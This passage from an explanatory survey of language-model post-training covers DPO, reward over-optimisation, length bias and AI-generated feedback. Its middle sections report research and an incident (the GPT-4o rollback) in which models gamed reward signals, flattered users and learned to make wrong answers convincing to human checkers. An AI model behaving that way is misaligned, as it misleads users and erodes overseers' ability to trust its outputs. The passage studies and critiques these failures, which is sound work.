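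In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that, under idealised assumptions, training directly on the comparisons and training through a reward model lead to the same policy, but they found that the results differ in practice. On Reddit summaries, they compared ordinary DPO with an online version that sampled 25 summaries per post and paired the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. Both versions used the same loss, settings and human comparisons. The online version performed clearly better, and a round of it improved even a model already trained with DPO.

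One proposed explanation is that judging is easier than generating. Checking a route through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding a route requires the right turn at every junction. A limited number of comparisons may therefore be enough to train a reward model to judge outputs, and reinforcement learning can then search for a policy whose outputs the model scores highly. In line with this, reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as larger ones.

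Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the advantage of online training. Adding posts to nearly triple the training set barely improved results further, which suggests that online training doesn't help simply by providing more examples. They also predicted that the advantage would vanish wherever judging an output was as hard as generating one. When summaries were limited to two words, online training gained at most about one percentage point. It gained nothing when the reward counted words shared with a human-written summary, because judging then requires knowing that summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it.

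The second of these tests is more convincing. Two-word summaries also leave little room for differences in quality, which could shrink any method's advantage. All the experiments concerned summarisation, and GPT-4o, rather than people, judged the summaries in the main comparison. The experiments compared two ways of using preferences, so they help explain why a separate reward model is worth training, but they do not directly measure what preferences add to imitation.

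### One stage after the other, or both at once

A single training stage could combine imitation and rewards, using demonstrations to help on problems the model cannot yet solve and rewards to refine its own attempts. Several teams built such methods for mathematical reasoning in 2025 and reported better results than with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of that advantage to faulty baselines. To save memory, training programs split each batch into pieces and add up the gradients before updating the model. With one memory-saving option, the popular DeepSpeed library used the gradient from the first piece and silently dropped the rest. The mixed methods ran on other software, so the bug lowered only the scores of the fine-tuned models they were compared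 with.

A second bug, in OpenRLHF, averaged the pieces' losses without weighting them by length. If one piece has 100 response tokens with a mean loss of 1 and another has 900 with a mean loss of 2, the true mean is 1.9, but the program would calculate 1.5. Fixing both bugs raised the average score of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 48.3 to 54.0, and most of the gain came from the DeepSpeed fix. Another team's baseline was weak because of its settings, including a learning rate ten times lower. For two of the five mixed methods, Limozin and colleagues could not fully check how the original baselines had been trained.

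They then compared the corrected sequence with the mixed methods. The averages cover six mathematics tests for Qwen and five for Llama:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| Best mixed method | 53.2 | 21.5 |

The gap is much larger for Llama, whose pretraining put less emphasis on mathematics. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama began reinforcement learning with about 60 per cent of the possible reward. In the two mixed methods that the researchers reran, it started near zero and never passed 30 per cent in 500 steps. Nearly all its samples were bad, and the few demonstrations mixed in were not enough to solve this problem. This result also limits the claim that training only draws out existing abilities, since Llama needed 46,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 before rewards became useful.

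The sequence also needed less computation. With only 50 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen still averaged 55.6 while using a little over half the computation of the less demanding of the two rerun methods. One mixed method did better than the sequence on tests outside mathematics, at 62.5 against 59.9. The comparison didn't include a mixed method applied to a model that had already been properly fine-tuned, which might do better still.

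These results concern mathematics, where a program marks each answer right or wrong, and they only partly carry over to human preferences. A reward model can still rank eight poor responses, so training gets some signal even from a weak starting point. But its scores are unreliable for text unlike its training responses, which is a separate reason to start with a model whose responses annotators have already ranked. *AlpacaFarm*, Kirk and colleagues' experiments and Tülu 3 all put imitation first and never tested another order.

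The results also don't count against adding some imitation to the preference stage, as Meta did with Llama 3. The model had already been through supervised fine-tuning by then, so the extra fine-tuning loss served to preserve good answers rather than teach them from scratch.

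## What goes wrong when a model is trained to win approval

Preference optimisation improves answers only as far as the judgements guiding it are sound. A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it scores some responses higher than people would. People also sometimes choose the worse of two answers, and a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would repeat the mistake. Collecting more comparisons helps bring the reward model's scores closer to people's judgements but does little to correct those judgements.

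Training exploits both kinds of error automatically. A few of the policy's responses to a prompt happen to contain something the reward model overrates, such as an unnecessary closing paragraph. These responses score higher than the value model predicted, so PPO raises the probability of their tokens. The next batch contains more such paragraphs, and the increase continues for as long as the reward model overrates them. Over-optimisation begins when the score keeps rising but real quality stops improving.

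Even random errors in the reward model's scores make optimisation less effective. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an unrelated error, and the two vary equally. The highest-scoring of 100 responses scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, but only half of that lead is quality, because selecting by score favours lucky errors as much as good answers. Quality still rises with the score in this case, but it falls when the errors grow as the policy moves away from the responses that annotators compared. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model gives even higher scores to answers that are far too long.

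### Measuring over-optimisation

Tracking real quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a model in place of human judges. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the "gold" standard and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against those models. They could then check the gold score at any point with very little effort.

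The small reward model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The researchers described the curves using $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. For picking the best of $n$ samples, and for PPO, the gain in gold score was

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ describes how quickly quality improves at first, and $b$ describes how strongly errors reduce it. Each method has its own values. With made-up values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = 2.5$, equivalent to choosing from about 1,400 samples, and the gain falls to zero at $d = 5$. The PPO curve bends more gently because a logarithm grows slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results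 for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so their errors did less damage. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it also over-optimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score, and found that the PPO formula also fit DPO-type methods well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

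Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The smaller of $K$ and $\log M$ sets the limit. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, the comparisons contain too little information to guide the policy further, and more optimisation mostly risks exploiting errors. The test of this formula used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gain, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1 per cent. A curve in $\log M$ without the square root explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact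 form is uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish fast. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy. Their study and that of Gao and colleagues both used a reward model as the gold standard, so neither captures the mistakes human raters make.

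### Limits, fresh comparisons and ensembles

The KL penalty is the standard protection, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but didn't change the gold score at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Stopping before the gold score peaks still helps a lot. They also found that PPO moves much further in KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar gain, so a limit that suits one method can't simply be reused for the other.

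Fresh comparisons address the cause more directly, because annotators then see the responses that exploit the current reward model and can mark them down. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k$$

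A single PPO run's gain at its peak is $bd$. Four rounds would therefore yield $1 + \log 4$, or about 2.4, times as much gain at the same distance. This calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The researchers did not test the prediction by experiment, but it gives a reason for the regular new batches that Anthropic and Meta collected.

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and can count only the lowest score. Exploiting an error in one model then gains nothing unless the others share it. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation, and one that found they did not eliminate it. That limit is unsurprising when all the reward models learn from the same comparisons. If the annotators favoured long answers, every model will probably give long answers higher scores.

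### Longer answers

Excessive length is the best-documented error. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions, votes on a technical forum, and machine-generated preferences between dialogue responses. To separate the effect of length from other factors, they grouped responses into 20-token length ranges and measured how much the reward rose within each range. They also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on how close a response came to a target length.

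| | General questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of PPO over the SFT model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

A reward based only on the length of the answers did about as well as a learned reward model. The answers were judged by language models, which may themselves favour length, but length alone doesn't explain the result. On general questions, choosing the longest of eight SFT responses gave answers averaging 141 tokens that won only 48 per cent of the time, while the model trained on the length-only reward won 56 per cent with 118 tokens. The trained model lost part of this advantage when the researchers removed the KL penalty. They suggest that the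 penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to lengthen its answers with description.

Several remedies shortened the answers. On general questions, rescaling the rewards cut the average length to 128 tokens, and these answers still won 49 per cent of comparisons with standard PPO. Leaving long responses out of the updates gave 127 tokens and 48 per cent. Tripling the KL penalty gave 120 tokens but only 45 per cent. No method worked on all three datasets. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward stopped the model from learning at all on two of them.

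Correcting the reward model is hard as well. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the general-question data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy also fell, from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent. That is barely above guessing, so the reward model had learned little besides length. Augmenting the training data worked better, cutting the correlation to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy.

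Length-controlled scoring, which AlpacaEval uses for its win rates, compares answers as if they were equally long. This measures a finished model more fairly but does not change what training rewards. Adding a length correction to the training objective does not stop over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that the correction might even make over-optimisation worse, presumably because the policy exploits other errors instead.

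### Hedging

Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much because they had told annotators to reward epistemic humility. This is plausible because an annotator who can't check an answer can still see whether it sounds cautious, so a policy can gain reward by hedging even on questions with a plain answer. However, Ouyang and colleagues did not test this explanation by training another model under different instructions. Raters can also favour confident answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people approved flawed answers that sounded assertive.

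Hedged wording is also a poor guide to how certain a model is. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured the probabilities that 13 open models gave to the options in multiple-choice questions. After post-training, the released models' median probability for their chosen answer was between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy. A model could therefore add cautious phrases to its answers and still be overconfident. The natural remedy is to change the annotators' instructions. Counting how often the model hedges on questions it gets right and on those it gets wrong would test whether this works.

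### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. Their accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When the researchers replied to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

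"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human preferences encourage sycophancy. GPT-4 labelled how the two responses differed on 23 features in each of 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people chose. People also tended to favour truthful responses, and no single feature changed the probability that a response was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

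*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* tested the reward model used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, it compared the scores of a persuasive response that agreed with the user and a correction. The agreeing response scored higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45 per cent of the time. Each agreeing response was the most convincing of 4,096, so ordinary sycophantic answers would probably score lower.

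A small bias in a reward model can have a large effect on the policy, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief in a prompt 30 per cent of the time, and annotators choose agreement over correction 55 per cent of the time. The reward model then scores agreement 0.2 higher than correction. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the best policy agrees 76 per cent of the time.

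More generally, Shapira and colleagues prove that optimisation increases sycophancy exactly when agreement correlates positively with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting model's responses. If that model almost never agrees with the user's false belief, optimisation has little agreement to amplify. In their experiments, public reward models gave agreeing responses a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of many samples increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

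This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects. As reinforcement learning went on, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. But using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 samples reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. The total effect depends on how many prompts increase sycophancy and how many reduce it.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.2 brings agreement back to 30 per cent. Shapira and colleagues prove that a correction of this form prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the trained policy as little as possible. They did not train a model with it, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when it was used to choose among sampled responses. The penalty requires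 a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and the policy could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler method. Before the reward model scored a response, they inserted an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The reward model then consistently made less sycophantic choices, but it still fell far short of a judge that always recognised the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, such a judge could find a truthful response among 4,096 samples about 75 per cent of the time, while the ordinary reward model picked one about 25 per cent of the time. Across the whole set of misconceptions, the modified reward model did only somewhat better than the ordinary one.

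### Where sycophancy comes from

Preference training is not the only source of sycophancy, since Sharma and colleagues found it already present when reinforcement learning began. Yao and colleagues followed five families of models from pretraining to release and concluded that the term "sycophancy" covers two behaviours.

Every base model tested already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and shifted further towards an answer suggested by a professor than towards one from an unreliable stranger. When a user objected to a correct answer with only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept the answer, but every post-trained model gave in more often than its base model did. The released models abandoned over half of the correct answers they had given with low confidence, and between 6 and 52 per cent of those they had given with the highest confidence.

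Models gave in this way as early as supervised fine-tuning. In the Tülu 3 family, the SFT model gave in most and DPO reduced the problem, whereas in OLMo 2 the problem grew with every stage. The data and settings therefore matter more than whether preference optimisation is used.

The study also shows that a test can understate sycophancy if it gives the user's suggestion before the question. A model changes its answer only if the suggestion shifts its preferences by more than the lead its own answer had. A suggestion worth 2 points overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 3. Post-training increased these leads, so models appeared less sycophantic when the suggestion came first, even though many gave it at least as much weight as before. When the same suggestion came after the model had answered, the post-trained models adopted it on 61 to 100 per cent of the questions they had got right,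 compared with 12 to 52 per cent when it came first. A useful test should therefore include a second turn and compare answers with equal leads.

Yao and colleagues mainly tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so their figures may not apply to larger models that reason before answering. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object more broadly that research on sycophancy does not measure whether people perceive a model's responses as sycophantic.

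### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has not published an experiment that separates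 the effects of the changes.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, since that person may hold the mistaken belief. A hired annotator might not share it.

OpenAI's standard tests of the updated model's ability and behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. That comparison relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and user preferences, so it had the same weakness as the new reward signal and was unlikely to reveal that weakness. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

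OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had responded to early use by changing the model's system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a release even when user metrics looked good. These tests should catch a repeat of the same failure, but only for the forms of sycophancy they cover.

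### Convincing people of wrong answers

More worryingly, training may make wrong answers harder for people to detect. Wen and colleagues tested this by having people judge a model's answers from before and after PPO. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. People could consult the story and had three minutes to decide whether to believe the model. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to test it.

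| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, judgements of such arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers to questions about stories. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

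The experiment had serious flaws, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward model saw none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was correct. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of a realistic design, although their paper does not mention it.

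Chandna and colleagues repeated the story task using general preferences. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, used a newer policy model and added a reasoning step. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. They then kept the other changes but shortened the policy's stories and hid them from the reward model again. Accuracy stayed near chance, although it did not fall as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model failed to learn the task, but it may not be the only reason for the original result.

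They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study. The original experiment is therefore still decent evidence that people can be fooled when training rewards arguments nobody has checked, but weak evidence that ordinary preference training does this when the policy and reward model have the information they need.

The best remedy is to let the judge check the answer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often. But this requires a known answer, which most requests to an assistant lack. They also tried to detect the PPO model's wrong programs from its internal activity. Their method did little better than guessing, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

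## Replacing human writers and rankers with models

Since 2022, language models have increasingly replaced people as judges of other models' answers, and they now write most of the demonstrations too. A model trained for approval picks up its judge's mistakes. People still contribute, but they do different work from the annotators who wrote and ranked answers for InstructGPT.

### Demonstrations written by models

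Other researchers were already using models to write demonstrations when Meta found in 2023 that its model often answered as well as its annotators. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 produce its own training data, starting from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step, a program gave GPT-3 a list of eight instructions, six written by people and two that GPT-3 had generated earlier, and GPT-3 continued the list. This suits a base model because continuing a list is ordinary text prediction. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for the new instructions, following examples from other tasks.

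Some of this data was unbalanced. For example, when the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 mostly wrote correct sentences. For classification tasks, the researchers therefore had it pick the label first and then write a matching input. The program discarded instructions that closely resembled existing ones, and examples with obvious faults, such as an answer that repeated the input. This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples.

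One of the researchers checked 200 of the generated examples and found that 92 per cent of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58 per cent of the answers were acceptable. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the generated data still raised its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model trained on human demonstrations. The score measures overlap with a reference answer, and the original GPT-3 did badly partly because its answers rambled on past the point where they should have stopped. A model can learn to attempt a task and then stop even if many of its example answers are wrong, but it is much less likely to learn new facts from text it wrote itself.

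Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started from the same 175 tasks but used a better writer, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had been trained with human feedback. Generating 52,000 instructions and answers cost less than 500 dollars, or about one cent per demonstration. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours and cost under 100 dollars. In a small blind comparison judged by the five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times. In the larger test by Dubois and colleagues, crowd workers preferred a LLaMA model trained on 52,000 demonstrations from text-davinci-003 only 40.7 per cent of the time.

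Lambert dates the wider switch to the arrival of models as capable as GPT-4, because earlier ones such as GPT-3.5 were too unreliable to write or check training data. Datasets then grew quickly, from about 10 million tokens in Alpaca's to about 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection of reasoning examples. Lambert thinks strong models now write better answers than most people could at that scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

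### Comparisons based on written principles

Anthropic was the first to replace human comparisons on a large scale. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without anyone labelling harmful outputs. People still judged helpfulness, but a model judged harmlessness by applying 16 principles that the researchers wrote as part of a "constitution".

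In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to elicit a harmful response, perhaps by recommending an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The program then has the model criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it, perhaps as a warning that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers repeated this four times per prompt and fine-tuned a base model on the revisions. The revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers, although the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated and large models did about as well without them.

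The second stage produces the comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes two responses, and a feedback model reads the conversation, one of the principles, and the responses labelled A and B. The label is computed from the probabilities that the feedback model gives to "A" and "B" as its next token. If these are 0.3 and 0.1, the label is a 75 per cent preference for A. Training the reward model on these graded labels worked much better than training it on only the winner. When the feedback model reasoned in writing first, its preferences were close to 0 or 100 per cent, so the researchers limited those labels to between 40 and 60 per cent.

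The reward model learned from 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. After reinforcement learning, crowd workers found the assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. However, the human labels came from an earlier project in which workers often rewarded evasive answers. In the new evaluation, the researchers told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were harmless. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect the new instructions rather than better judgement.

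Changing a model's instructions is much easier than collecting human labels again. Over-trained versions of the assistant sometimes added stock phrases, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve.

### Comparing AI labels with human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a more direct comparison between reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and from human feedback. They took existing pairs of responses with human labels and had Google's PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs. They then trained a reward model and a much smaller policy on each set of labels, and people judged the results:

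| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue preferred to the SFT model's | 64% | 63% |
| Responses to harmful prompts rated harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When people directly compared a model trained on AI labels with one trained on human labels, they preferred the first model's summaries 50 per cent of the time and its helpful dialogue 52 per cent of the time, so neither method was significantly better.

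PaLM 2 Large matched the human label on 78 per cent of summary pairs, while earlier estimates of agreement between people on this dataset ranged from 73 to 77 per cent. The comparison probably favours the model, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the annotator had been confident. With the best prompts, the model matched 69 per cent of the helpfulness labels and 72 per cent of the harmlessness labels.

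The order of the responses also affected the model's choice. To reduce this effect, the researchers had it judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If it gives response A a 70 per cent chance when A comes first and 40 per cent when A comes second, the label is 55 per cent. Smaller models depended much more on the order:

| Labelling model | Agreement with people on summaries | Same position chosen after swapping |
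|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 Extra Small | 62.7% | 56% |

Even when the smallest model provided the labels, a policy of the same size trained on them wrote summaries that people preferred to the SFT model's 68 per cent of the time. The researchers also had this small model judge responses directly during reinforcement learning, without a reward model. It rated each response from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from the version with a reward model 60 per cent of the time, possibly because the reward model went out of date as the policy changed.

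### Building a preference dataset

Lambert credits cheap AI labels with opening preference training to people who could not afford human labels. *UltraFeedback* (2023) provided the first prominent dataset of AI labels. GPT-4 scored four responses from a varied pool of models for each of about 64,000 prompts. A reward model trained only on these labels predicted people's choices 66.8 per cent of the time across four tests, over 6 points better than earlier open reward models.

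Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on dialogues from ChatGPT and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, whose responses GPT-4 had scored. For each prompt, they paired the highest-scored response with one of the other three, chosen at random. Zephyr outscored the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MT-Bench. But GPT-4 also grades MT-Bench, so Zephyr may have partly learned to produce responses that GPT-4 scores highly.

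A newer pipeline comes from Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues (2026), in *AMALIA Technical Report*. AMALIA is an assistant for European Portuguese, built by extending the training of a 9-billion-parameter model. The team prepared its comparisons as follows:

1. They drew 200,000 prompts from their fine-tuning data. They had already removed duplicate prompts, answers in which another model described itself, and synthetic examples that a scoring model rated below 5 out of 6.
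2. They tried several models as writers and got the best results from AMALIA's own fine-tuned version, which wrote 32 responses to each prompt.
3. ArmoRM, an open reward model, scored all 6.4 million responses.
4. The highest-scored response to each prompt became the chosen one for DPO, and the lowest-scored became the rejected one.
5. They tested the trained model and built different pairs for the skills that had got worse.

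Pairing the highest-scored and lowest-scored responses to a prompt produces a strong contrast. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 32 responses are about 4.1 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for two picked at random. But this pairing also favours responses that the judge overrates.

AMALIA improved overall but got worse at mathematics and following instructions. The team suspects that ArmoRM favoured responses that broke some of the prompt's constraints, which reward models often judge poorly. For mathematics, they therefore took the chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. This requires no judge, but it assumes that the larger model's answer is better, which won't always be true on easy problems. The final mixture of 478,000 pairs also included more Portuguese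 examples and several public datasets.

### Cost, noise and bias

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs $1 or more, sometimes over $10, while a label from a strong model costs less than one cent. At those prices, 478,000 comparisons would cost at least $478,000 from people and less than $4,780 from a model. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels were over ten times cheaper than human ones.

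Human data also takes longer to collect. In Lambert's example, a small contract worth about $500,000 delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and developers expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones because of quality problems. A judge model can label the current policy's responses whenever developers need labels.

As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human labels as noisy but with little bias, and AI labels as consistent but biased. The difference matters because noise averages out over many labels and bias does not. Suppose people are evenly split between two styles of answer. With 100 human labels, the estimated share who prefer the first style will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. If a judge model favours that style 60 per cent of the time, 10,000 labels will give an estimate very close to 60 per cent, and more labels will not bring it closer to 50.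 Human labels don't fully remove this problem, because people also share biases, such as a preference for long or agreeable answers.

Lambert cites studies in which models judged inconsistently and favoured their own responses. A policy trained on labels from such a model can learn its biases along with its better judgements. Lee and colleagues warn that training may amplify these biases, and recommend trained human experts as the standard for medicine, law and employment.

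Developers can also combine human and AI labels. Lee and colleagues gained nothing by adding AI labels to human ones, although they thought other ways of combining them might work. Lambert cites later studies on a broader range of tasks, where the best results came from sending difficult comparisons to people and most of the rest to a model.

### Copying a stronger model's style or its ability

Using a stronger model's answers as demonstrations can make a model seem more capable than it is. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the resulting models as competitive with ChatGPT, but on more targeted tests the models closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's style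 much better than its factual knowledge.

Alpaca had already shown signs of this. Its answers were typically short, like its teacher's, but Taori and colleagues noticed that it made things up often, even compared with its teacher. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam instead of Dodoma. A stronger teacher may make this worse, because its answers contain more facts unfamiliar to the student.

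Later work shows that imitation can transfer ability when there are enough demonstrations and they include the reasoning. For Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air base model on 9.01 million public examples, many with reasoning or tool use by models such as DeepSeek-R1. Before any reinforcement learning, the model scored 90.8 per cent on a 2025 mathematics competition, while GLM-4.5-Air, the developer's own assistant built from the same base model, scored 84.2 per cent. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Rufus-Air scored 68.2 per cent and GLM-4.5-Air scored 73.9 per cent. Mathematics made up 29 per cent of the training tokens and other science and technical subjects only 9 per cent, so the results fit the exception that Gudibande and colleagues found for tasks the training data covers heavily.

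Ordinary imitation also gives a student little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer and the teacher assess each token. In a common version, the advantage for each token $y_t$ of the answer to a prompt $x$ is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_1 \cdots y_{t-1})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1 \cdots y_{t-1})}$$

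where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.1, the advantage is 1.39 and training makes the token more likely. Several 2026 recipes use this method with many specialised teachers.

If models keep training on their own outputs, rare facts and styles can also disappear, a problem known as model collapse. Lambert considers this largely avoidable if developers mix in human data, use varied teacher models, and remove duplicates and poor answers.

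### A recipe with no new annotation

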